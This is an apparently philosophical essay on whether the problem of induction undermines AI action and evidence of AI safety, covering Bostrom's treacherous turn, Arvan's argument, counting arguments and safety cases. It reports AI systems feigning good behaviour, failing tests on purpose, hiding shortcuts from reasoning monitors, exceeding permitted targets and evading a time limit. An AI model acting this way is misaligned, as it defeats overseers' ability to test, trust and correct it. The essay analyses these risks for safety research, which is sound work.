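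*p* × T > (1 − *p*) × F, that is, when *p* > F / (T + F)

If a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, a person should believe whatever she is more than 80% sure of. If it is 199 times as bad, she needs to be more than 99.5% sure. A person with the lower threshold and a machine with the higher one could both be 99% confident that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing, but only the person would believe it.

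This example also gives the forecaster little support. The machine is still 99% confident about the bread, and it can use that credence to choose actions by their expected value, whether or not the credence counts as a belief. To conclude that suspending judgement would paralyse the machine, the forecaster must also assume that it acts only on beliefs or that it has no credences at all.

He also has to explain why the machine would suspend judgment just because it is permitted to. Smith distinguishes the claim that two people can rationally respond differently from the claim that one person could rationally go either way. If the machine could go either way, we would need to know what determines which way it goes. Jonathan Weisberg argues that there is some randomness in how people process evidence, so the same person might reach a different view on another occasion. If machines were like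 this, one copy might freeze while another took over the world.

Roger White, whose 2005 paper started the current debate, thinks permissivism is incoherent. He imagines someone who has no evidence about a claim and takes one of two pills at random, knowing that one will make her believe the claim and the other will make her disbelieve it. Once she has her belief, she should give it up, because she knows she could just as easily have acquired the opposite one. White thinks anyone who regards belief and disbelief as equally rational responses to her evidence is in the same position.

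The forecaster seems vulnerable to this objection, since he says that the machine would be rational not to trust experience. But White's two pills produce contrary beliefs, whereas a machine that suspends judgement about induction does not deny that induction works. The machine and the forecaster might agree on how likely induction is to work and differ only about how bad it would be to be wrong.

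If the forecaster and the machine differ about more than that, the standard replies to White don't help much. Schoenfield replies that someone with a rational way of assessing evidence always regards it as a better route to the truth than its rivals. To use this reply, the forecaster would have to think he is better at finding the truth about induction than a machine he calls superintelligent.

In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec argue that the usual motives for denying permissivism either rest on a misunderstanding of it or beg the question. They have also described a room of ten people who share the same evidence but reason about it differently. On every question, nine of them agree and are right, and the tenth is wrong. Nobody can predict who the tenth will be, and in the long run each person is right 90% of the time. It seems rational for each of them to believe what her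 own method recommends, even though on every question one of them disagrees with the rest.

Smith accepts that different methods may be equally reliable, but asks what two people who know this should do when they disagree. Neither has reason to think her own method was the one that worked this time, so both should apparently suspend judgement. A forecaster is in a similar position if he expects that a machine at least as reliable as he is will suspend judgement about induction, although the machine does not exist yet.

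Some permissivists avoid White's objection by saying that both responses are rational only while the people who hold them do not realise that both are. This does not help the forecaster, whose whole defence is to point out that both are rational. In any case, permissivism may not extend to arguments about scepticism. Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that in many philosophical disputes it cannot vindicate all the parties, though its supporters had hoped it could.

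### A machine with a stricter standard

The forecaster's best reply may be that the machine has different aims. Suppose an accountant may approve an expense only if she has seen the original receipt, and a shopkeeper has lost the receipt for a new freezer that is now running in his shop. Given her instructions, the accountant is right to refuse the expense, but the shopkeeper still has no reason to doubt that he bought the freezer.

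A superintelligent machine might be like the accountant. Its developers might have told it to act only on claims it can justify completely, or punished errors so heavily in training that its threshold for belief came close to 1. It would then stop because of its own aims, and nobody else would have reason to share its doubts. The forecaster avoids both halves of the dilemma, since he and the machine are each behaving rationally by their own standards.

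The drawback is that the forecast now depends on a particular design. The strict standard would have to cover everything the machine relies on, including its memory and sensors, because a standard that covered only its conclusions about customers would let the machine carry on with most tasks. The standard would also have to treat inaction as needing no justification. And it would have to let the machine work during training, even though the machine would face Hume's problem every time it opened a file it had saved an hour earlier.

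Such a machine would probably be paralysed, but developers would have little reason to build it and less reason to keep it. They could build one by accident, if it took an instruction such as "make sure you are right before you act" far more literally than anyone intended, or if it applied the strict standard only to drastic and irreversible steps. A machine that did its ordinary work but held back from seizing power would be very welcome. But its restraint would come from how its developers had specified its goals and would have little to do with superior intelligence.

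### What present systems do

Present AI systems have not solved Hume's problem either, so they give us some evidence about how a machine behaves without a solution. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, nearly all of it by people who relied on induction without having solved the problem. The text includes Hume's argument, but it also includes recipes, repair manuals and Hume's account of leaving his doubts to play backgammon. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks. Even if people get past sceptical doubts because of how they evolved, a model could learn the resulting behaviour from the text without having evolved.

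The non-profit METR measures how difficult a task AI systems can complete. It gives human professionals and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software, and times the people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the task's difficulty, not the AI agents' working time, which is usually several times shorter than the people's.

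METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier tasks and has since added harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A person or a model doing a long programming task constantly relies on past experience, for instance when assuming that a command will do today what it did yesterday.

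A time horizon puts a limit on how often doubt could be stopping a model. Suppose that a model completes half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, that each task takes 500 steps, and that at each step the model has a chance *d* of giving up for good because it can't answer the sceptic. To finish half the time it needs

(1 − *d*)⁵⁰⁰ ≥ 0.5

so *d* can be at most about 0.0014, even if every failure were due to sceptical doubt. These numbers are only illustrations, but any task with hundreds of steps gives a small limit.

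Most AI failures probably have causes other than the problem of induction. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the 2025 model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Doubt about induction applies equally to all these tasks, so it cannot explain why a model always completes some and never completes others. A lack of particular skills explains this much better.

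There is also evidence that developers can change how readily a model stops. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in the public product, and that the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

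The earlier model kept going when it should have stopped, which is the opposite of paralysis. Astra's result shows that a model can become both more restrained and more capable, since it also scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. This somewhat supports the idea of a machine that refuses to take certain steps. But Astra's restraint concerned what it was permitted to do, which a developer can specify and test, and it isn't evidence that the model had begun to doubt that the external world exists.

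### From present systems to a superintelligent one

These results refute the claim that any system without our evolutionary history would be unable to act without an answer to the sceptic. But Corabi's claim is about a superintelligent system, and present models may carry on partly because they are not very good at philosophy. A student who doesn't follow Hume's argument won't be troubled by it, but she might be if she understood it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

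Later models may close this gap. If they do, how much we should learn depends on when the forecaster expected trouble. Suppose he gives a 50% chance that machines never freeze, and spreads the other 50% equally over ten levels of ability at which freezing might begin. If machines pass four of the levels without freezing, his credence that they will freeze at a later level should fall to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If he had put the whole 50% on the highest level, his credence would stay at 50%, and present evidence could neither weaken nor support his forecast.

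*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad abilities from excellent performance on one type of task. It also mentions Schneider's distinction between a superintelligence, which exceeds people in virtually every domain, and a "savant" AI. A savant might be brilliant at programming and biology but poor at philosophy. It could be extremely dangerous, and it would be the least likely to be affected by Hume's scepticism.

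A more direct test would be to give models the same long tasks with and without an unanswered sceptical argument in their instructions, and compare how many they finish. Some models might write a page about the problem of induction and then complete the task anyway, which would suggest that their conclusions about justification do not control what they do. If the argument made little difference to any model, including those best at philosophy, that would count against Corabi. If the models best at assessing philosophical arguments also stopped work most often, he would have his first experimental support.

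## Sceptical arguments about evidence that an AI is safe

Such an experiment would tell us about other machines only if a model's behaviour in tests is a guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Two well-known arguments cast doubt on this to show that an AI's good behaviour is poor evidence that it is safe. Nick Bostrom argued that a dangerous AI might behave well on purpose until it was too strong to stop. Marcus Arvan argued that no amount of good behaviour can reveal what a language model has learned. Both rely on experience to persuade us to distrust a certain kind of experience, so a critic could accuse either of hypocrisy.

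### The treacherous turn

John Danaher's 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* examines the warning in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Danaher explains is based on three claims. The first superintelligent AI might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else simply by being first. Great intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal, so the AI's goal could be almost anything, including making paperclips. Whatever its goal, the AI would probably find it useful to acquire resources, some of which people need to stay alive.

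Developers could test an AI before giving it any power by keeping it in a "box", a closed environment that simulates realistic situations, and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many trials. Bostrom objected that a sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals would realise that good behaviour would get it released. It would cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was so strong that "human opposition is ineffectual". He called this the treacherous turn.

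He also described less obvious versions. An AI could deliberately fail difficult tests so that nobody noticed how capable it had become. It could guess that its programmers were monitoring its internal workings and adjust its thinking to look harmless. It might encourage them to destroy it, if it predicted that they would then build another AI with similar goals. Bostrom thought people might briefly be able to catch an AI just after it first had the idea of deceiving them, but it might quickly hide that it had had the idea.

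### The comparison with sceptical theism

Danaher noticed that some religious philosophers defend belief in God in much the same way. They are answering the argument that apparently pointless suffering is evidence against God. In William Rowe's example, a deer suffers unseen in a forest fire. No greater good seems to require this suffering, so probably none does. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that no greater good required, so there is probably no such God.

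Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is probably pointless". They say we know of only some goods and evils, and have no reason to think those are representative of the rest. God would know about all of them and might have reasons that no human could understand. Bostrom similarly rejects the step from "seems safe" to "is probably safe". Both defend a belief about a vastly superior mind by denying that we can work out its purposes from what we see.

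Sceptical theism may undermine both moral decisions and trust in revelation. Suppose a woman in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Normally she would free the child and call an ambulance. But if she thinks that apparently pointless suffering may serve some good beyond her understanding, then for all she knows, helping would prevent that good. Sehon concluded that a consistent sceptical theist should suffer from "moral paralysis". Wielenberg argued that a sceptical theist could not trust anything God had revealed either, because God might have unknowable reasons for lying. Sceptical theists have replied to these objections, and Danaher does not say who is right.

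Accepting the possibility of a treacherous turn would have less serious consequences, because it affects only what we believe about AI. Danaher still thought it would make us deeply suspicious of every AI system. If a clever enough AI would hide how clever it was, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be waiting for a chance to turn on us.

He offered two opposite reactions without choosing between them. The first is to dismiss the suspicion as absurd. On this view, Bostrom has merely applied Hume's doubt about induction to AI, and since we rightly ignore that doubt in everyday life, we should keep testing AI systems cautiously and learning from the results. The second is to conclude that Bostrom is right and should be far more worried than he is. In that case, we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already become dangerous.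 The benefits of AI would not justify continuing, because we could not tell whether an AI that helped us now would be good for us in the long run.

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala objected that we know enough about how existing systems work to be confident that none of them is plotting. Danaher agreed that he had gone too far, in a summary of his own paper for the IEET, a think tank concerned with new technologies. But he still doubted that anyone would recognise when a more advanced system became deceptive, since nobody knows what to look for. Sotala's objection was stronger then than it is now. Engineers assembled Watson from parts they had largely designed, whereas a modern language model acquires its abilities in training, and its developers can explain only some of what happens inside it.

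### A doubt with a motive behind it

Bostrom gives specific reasons to doubt that an AI's good behaviour will continue, whereas Hume gave no specific reason to expect bread to stop nourishing people. An AI with unfriendly goals would have a motive to behave well during testing, because it would achieve more by waiting, and it could do this by working out when people were testing it. Bostrom's doubt is therefore local, like the mechanic's warning that Roxanne's petrol gauge sticks, and not just a smaller version of Hume's, as the first reaction requires. Similarly, we can discount a restaurant's good hygiene report if the owner knew when the inspector was coming, without becoming sceptics about induction.

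The motive also makes Bostrom's doubt apply more to good behaviour than to bad, an asymmetry that sceptical theism lacks. If our limited understanding were the only reason for doubt, the doubt would apply equally to bad behaviour, because an AI that threatened people might have benevolent reasons that we could not grasp. But a dangerous AI has a reason to seem safe, while a safe AI usually has no reason to seem dangerous. Bad behaviour in a test can therefore be strong evidence of danger even if good behaviour is weak evidence of safety.

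Danaher mentions another difference that helps Bostrom. God is supposed to have created everything, so everything we observe should be evidence about God's intentions. Developers would see a new AI only in an artificial environment, so they would have much less evidence about its intentions.

Bostrom's reliance on experience does not make him a hypocrite either. His argument draws on what we know about people, who often deceive others to get what they want. Danaher gives the example of an academic who feigns a lack of interest in a colleague's research to get him to talk about it, so that he can steal it. If an AI deceived its testers, our evidence about people would be as good as before, so the argument does not undermine itself. It does cast doubt on tests of ability. If AI systems sometimes fail these tests on purpose, people who use them to predict when AI will become dangerous may predict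 too late a date.

The value of good behaviour as evidence depends on how well a dangerous AI could imitate a safe one. Suppose a safe AI passes every test, and a dangerous one has a chance *d* of passing each test, independently of the others. Then after *n* passes in a row:

odds that the AI is safe = starting odds × (1/*d*)ⁿ

If we start at even odds, twenty passes make it practically certain that the AI is safe when *d*, the chance that a dangerous AI passes a test, is 0.5. They raise the probability to about 89% when *d* is 0.9, but only to about 55% when *d* is 0.99. If a dangerous AI always passes, the probability stays at 50% however many tests we run. Real tests may provide less evidence than the formula implies, because an AI that had learned to recognise one test would probably recognise similar ones too.

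A deceptive AI that never slips resembles a sceptical scenario, because it would produce the same observations as a safe one. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly complains that the book does not offer "a testable theory that can be falsified with data". This is a fair objection to anyone who treats every good result as a sign of more skilful deception. But an AI would have to become that skilful first, so if AI systems tend to become deceptive, we should expect less able ones to try deception and get caught, and we can look for such cases.

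If a dangerous AI could imitate a safe one perfectly, good behaviour would not change the odds that an AI is safe. It would not be evidence of danger either, so anyone who thinks disaster likely needs another reason. Bostrom's reason is his three claims about goals and power. Danaher suggests that an infinitesimal risk of human extinction is not enough for us to take a scenario seriously, but that a risk of 5% or 10% may be. Bostrom's claims make the treacherous turn more than a bare possibility by giving an AI a motive for it, but we need evidence about the systems people are actually building to judge whether the risk is near 5%.

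### Arvan's proof

Arvan thinks no such evidence can help. He published his argument, which he calls a proof, in the journal *AI & Society* and then wrote a popular version for *Scientific American*, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). In the steps below, a "function" is a rule that determines what a model does in every possible situation.

1. Researchers can find out which function a language model has learned only by observing its outputs and its internal activity.
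2. They can observe it in only finitely many situations, and there are endlessly many others.
3. For every function that always produces good behaviour, infinitely many others agree with it in everything observed so far but produce bad behaviour later.
4. So no observations can show that the model has learned a good function.
5. Since the bad functions vastly outnumber the good ones, the model has probably learned a bad one.

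Step 3 applies the grue and quus puzzles to language models. In Arvan's example, one function is "tell humans the truth". Another is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at the start of 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its goals. When Scientific American published the article in January 2025, both functions fitted the same data.

That date has passed without any AI gaining power over humanity. If the second function is a prediction about a date, it has failed, though Arvan could replace it with one about 2036. If it is a prediction about what happens when a model gains power, nobody has tested it yet.

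Arvan relies heavily on scale. He says that ChatGPT appears to have about 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that users could give it an unlimited variety of prompts. But step 3 applies equally well to a thermostat. "Switches the heating on below 18 degrees" and "switches the heating on below 18 degrees until 2036" fit the same records. Scale matters more to step 1, because an engineer can open the thermostat and see that it contains no clock, but nobody can check trillions of parameters like that.

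*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) also applies quus to language models but reaches a milder conclusion. It accepts that learning from how people use words can explain why a model uses them correctly in situations close to its training. But such learning does not by itself justify assuming that the model will keep using them in the same way no matter how unfamiliar the situation is. That is sensible advice for anyone who tests AI systems. Arvan's proof cannot support this distinction between familiar and unfamiliar situations, because one of his bad functions could change in the next minute, during an ordinary task.

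### Gravity and other people

If steps 1 to 4 were sound, they would also apply to things we trust without hesitation. Physicists have observed gravity only finitely many times, and "gravity works until 2036" fits all their observations. A friend who has kept every secret so far may be following the rule "keep secrets until the age of forty". We cannot examine every connection in her brain, but most of us would still say we have good evidence that she is trustworthy.

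The comparison with people is awkward for Arvan's own recommendation. He says that we can get adequate behaviour from AI only as we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But our evidence that deterrents work is also finite, and nearly all of it comes from people. The hypothesis "avoids punishment until 2036" fits a model's record as well as "avoids punishment" does. If finite evidence cannot show that a model has learned to tell the truth, it cannot show that the model has learned to respond to deterrents either.

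He also cites past misbehaviour. In 2024, for example, Microsoft's Copilot told a user it could send an army of drones and robots to hunt him down, and a system from Sakana AI rewrote its own code to get round a time limit. These incidents are good reasons to expect more misbehaviour, but only for people who accept past behaviour as a guide to future behaviour.

The charge of hypocrisy has more force against Arvan than against Corabi. Someone who describes the problem of induction as unresolved can consistently use induction. But in step 4 Arvan sides with the sceptic about language models, so he is not entitled to infer their future behaviour from their past behaviour.

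A defender of Arvan might answer that gravity is a special case. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists prefer the simplest, and this has worked extremely well in the study of nature. A trained network is different because training can have complicated effects that nobody intended, and the network will be used in conditions that keep changing. These differences would justify assuming that gravity follows the simple rule but not that a language model does.

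Both halves of this answer rely on induction. Simple hypotheses have done well in the history of physics, but we need induction to expect them to keep doing so. We believe that training has complicated effects because researchers have seen examples. If step 4 were true, those examples could not support any conclusion about what networks tend to learn, including that they tend to learn complicated things.

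The defender can rescue the answer by giving up step 4. He is then making an ordinary claim about networks, which researchers can investigate.

### Whether training favours simple rules

Some research suggests that the defender has the contrast partly backwards. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes a network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) discusses evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. This bias helps them predict new cases only if the data also follow a simple pattern, as images of handwritten digits do. A network with the same bias would probably do worse on data that were closer to random.

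If training tends to produce simple functions, we should expect a trained network to have learned one. We can expect this without settling why we should prefer simpler hypotheses about nature, a question on which philosophers disagree. A rule that switches from honesty to lying at midnight on an arbitrary date is more complicated than one that is always honest, and nothing in ordinary training data would reward the extra complication. We still need induction to conclude that the next network will have the same bias as those researchers have studied.

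A simple rule can still be the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. They wanted it to learn to collect the coin, but when they put the coin somewhere else, they found that it had learned to go right. "Go right" is as simple as "get the coin", and both rules had fitted every training game. They fixed the problem by placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training games.

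*You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes a theory of learning which predicts that training can sometimes produce a simpler, less accurate model instead of a more complex and accurate one. A developer who wants an honest assistant should therefore worry less about rules that change at midnight in 2036 and more about simple rules that coincide with honesty during training, such as "say what the tester wants to hear".

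### Why counting alternatives is not enough

In step 5, Arvan moves from the number of bad functions to their probability. In a lottery where nearly all tickets lose, we can infer that any particular ticket will probably lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. To reason this way about functions, we need a probability measure, which assigns a probability to each possibility or group of possibilities so that the total is 1.

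An AI that tells the truth now could start lying on any later date, and these possibilities cannot all be equally probable. Let H be "always tells the truth", and let Lₙ be "tells the truth until day *n*, and lies from then on". There is one H, but there are infinitely many Lₙ, one for each day. If every Lₙ had the same probability above zero, their total would be infinite, and if every Lₙ had a probability of zero, their total would be zero. So some dates must be more probable than others, and the probabilities must shrink towards zero as the dates get later.

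Suppose, for example, that H starts with a probability of 1/2 and Lₙ with a probability of 1/2 × 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The Lₙ then share the other 1/2 between them. Each day on which the model tells the truth eliminates one of them, so that after N days:

P(H | truthful for N days) = (N + 1)/(N + 2)

After a year, the probability of H is 366/367, or about 99.7%. Infinitely many bad functions still fit the evidence, but their combined probability is only about 0.3%. Other starting probabilities would make H's probability rise faster or slower, but if it starts above zero and the model's answers keep being true, it will approach 1.

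Functions that change under a particular condition are harder to eliminate. If no test has ever given the model power over humanity, then "tells the truth until it gains power over humanity" has passed every test that H has passed, and the tests have not changed the odds between the two. A clean record counts against functions that change on an arbitrary date, but it is very little evidence about conditions that nobody has tested. Bostrom gives a reason to worry about power in particular, whereas nobody has given a reason to worry about an arbitrary untested condition, such as reading a poem about a certain animal.

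We also have to decide which possibilities to treat as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the edge, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Similarly, "a random function that fits the data" is incomplete until we say how the function is chosen.

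Training is a particular way of drawing functions, and we can observe which ones it produces. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope did this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), using an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 and 19,999 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on only 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10⁴³⁰⁰⁹⁶⁵⁶¹ functions answer all 992 correctly. If we count them equally, only one in 19,999 gets any given new problem right, so we would expect the network to get almost all new sums wrong, but trained networks do generalise to them.

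Networks can represent the bad functions. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than guessing on new data. Ordinary training started among many such networks but still produced a network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

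Someone could reply that we should give more probability to functions that a short computer program can produce, and that few of those would be good for us. A critic of this reply, commenting under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, points out that the weighting is "definitely not an indifference principle". It is a substantial assumption about which functions are likely, so it needs a defence.

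A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that friendly goals would have a tiny share of the probability on almost any reasonable measure, unless we build in a lot of specific information. The author replies that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. Training also supplies a lot of specific information, through human writing and human judgements about which answers are good. The commenter largely accepts this. As an off-the-cuff illustration, he puts the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but thinks it might rise to around 50% after training. On those numbers, whether a network is friendly depends almost entirely on its training, rather than on how rare friendly networks are among all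 the possible ones.

Belrose and Pope were responding to the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who had examined whether AI systems might be "schemers", which behave well in training as part of a longer plan. The version of the counting argument he finds most persuasive is looser than Arvan's. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would have led us to expect networks to fail on new data.

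This is a good reply to the counting argument, but it does not establish that powerful AI systems will behave well. The networks in these experiments faced new sums and new images of the kinds they had trained on, and none of them had anything to gain by waiting. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a treacherous turn would require a dramatic change in response to a subtle cue. But the cue might not be subtle, because the inputs a system receives while running a country's electricity grid could be very different from the questions it answers in a test.

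### Evidence from inside a network

Developers can also look for a rule inside a network, as the engineer does when she opens the thermostat. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that if we understood how the parts of an AI system work together, we could anticipate how it would respond to inputs nobody had tried.

Engineers have used mathematical proof to check simpler devices. In 1994 Intel recalled its Pentium processor, at a cost of $475 million, because the chip got some divisions slightly wrong. Nobody could test a processor on every pair of numbers it might have to divide, so Intel turned to methods that prove from a circuit's design that its answers will be right. Nobody can yet prove in this way that a language model is honest, partly because nobody can define honesty as exactly as division.

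Arvan would say that observations of a network's insides are also finite and fit infinitely many functions. The same is true of the thermostat, but finding no clock in it is still a good reason to think that it won't change its behaviour in 2036.

A more specific worry is that an AI could disguise its inner workings. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a network could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could tell it from harmless randomness. But it distinguishes what a network could contain from what training is likely to put there, and suggests that deception in trained networks may be much easier to find. Its author describes several ways researchers might succeed, but considers none of them more than 50% likely.

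### A measured reason for distrust

We can use results from actual models to judge which kinds of good behaviour to distrust, and by how much. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model has done a task properly or taken a shortcut. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it had improved.

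The written reasoning had become a worse guide to what the model was doing. This is a local doubt with a known cause. It gives us a reason to distrust a model's written reasoning when developers have penalised what it wrote there, but no reason to distrust the same model's arithmetic. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it gave this result as an example of why.

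The result also shows that appearances can become misleading even if a model has no treacherous plan of the kind Bostrom described. If training discouraged a model from mentioning shortcuts, it could learn to leave them out, whether or not it had any aims beyond the task. Google must also have had some other way of detecting shortcuts, since it counted ones that the model did not mention. Researchers found the fault in one source of evidence by relying on another, which they could not have done if Arvan's step 4 were true.

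### How a safety case handles these doubts

Developers who want to release an AI system can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI researchers have begun to sketch them for AI systems.

A developer might argue that an AI is safe because it is not capable of causing serious harm, because safeguards would stop it if it tried, or because it has no tendency to try. In Bostrom's versions of the treacherous turn, an AI might fail tests on purpose, which could undermine the first argument, or behave well on purpose, which could undermine the third. Deliberate failure could also undermine the second argument, which does not require knowing the AI's aims but does require a good estimate of its ability to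 get round the safeguards.

Suppose the company wants to claim that its bookkeeping assistant will alter fewer than one invoice in 1,000 without asking over the next six months. It has run 3,000 tests and found no unauthorised changes. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* is above about one in 1,000. So the tests just about support the claim at 95% confidence. To claim a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 clean tests.

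This calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions, and a careful safety case states them so that others can challenge them.

| Assumption | What could make it false | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| The logs record every change | A fault in the logging software | Compare a sample of invoices before and after each task |
| The assistant behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test | It recognises tests and is more careful in them | Make the tests harder to tell from real work, and see whether the rate changes |
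| Customers' invoices resemble the test invoices | Customers in a new country use a different format | Test it on invoices from that country |
| The assistant's written reasoning mentions its shortcuts | Training penalised it for mentioning them | Review the training, and look for shortcuts in the work itself |
| The past is some guide to the future | No particular reason | No independent check exists |

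Bostrom's argument is an objection to the second assumption, and the company can respond by improving its tests or relying less on them. Arvan's argument, if we leave out the counting, is an objection to the last assumption. The company can't answer it, but neither can the people who certify bridges, so it gives a regulator no reason to reject the company's case while accepting theirs.

The company can also make its case depend less on the assistant's aims by requiring a person to approve each change before the accounting software accepts it. The case would then depend on whether the software enforces the rule and whether the person reads what she approves, and engineers know how to test both.

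The case should also specify how much power the assistant has, because the treacherous turn is a change that comes with power. If a customer later lets the assistant make payments, the company needs to write a new case, because 3,000 tests with invoices did not show what it would do with access to a bank account.
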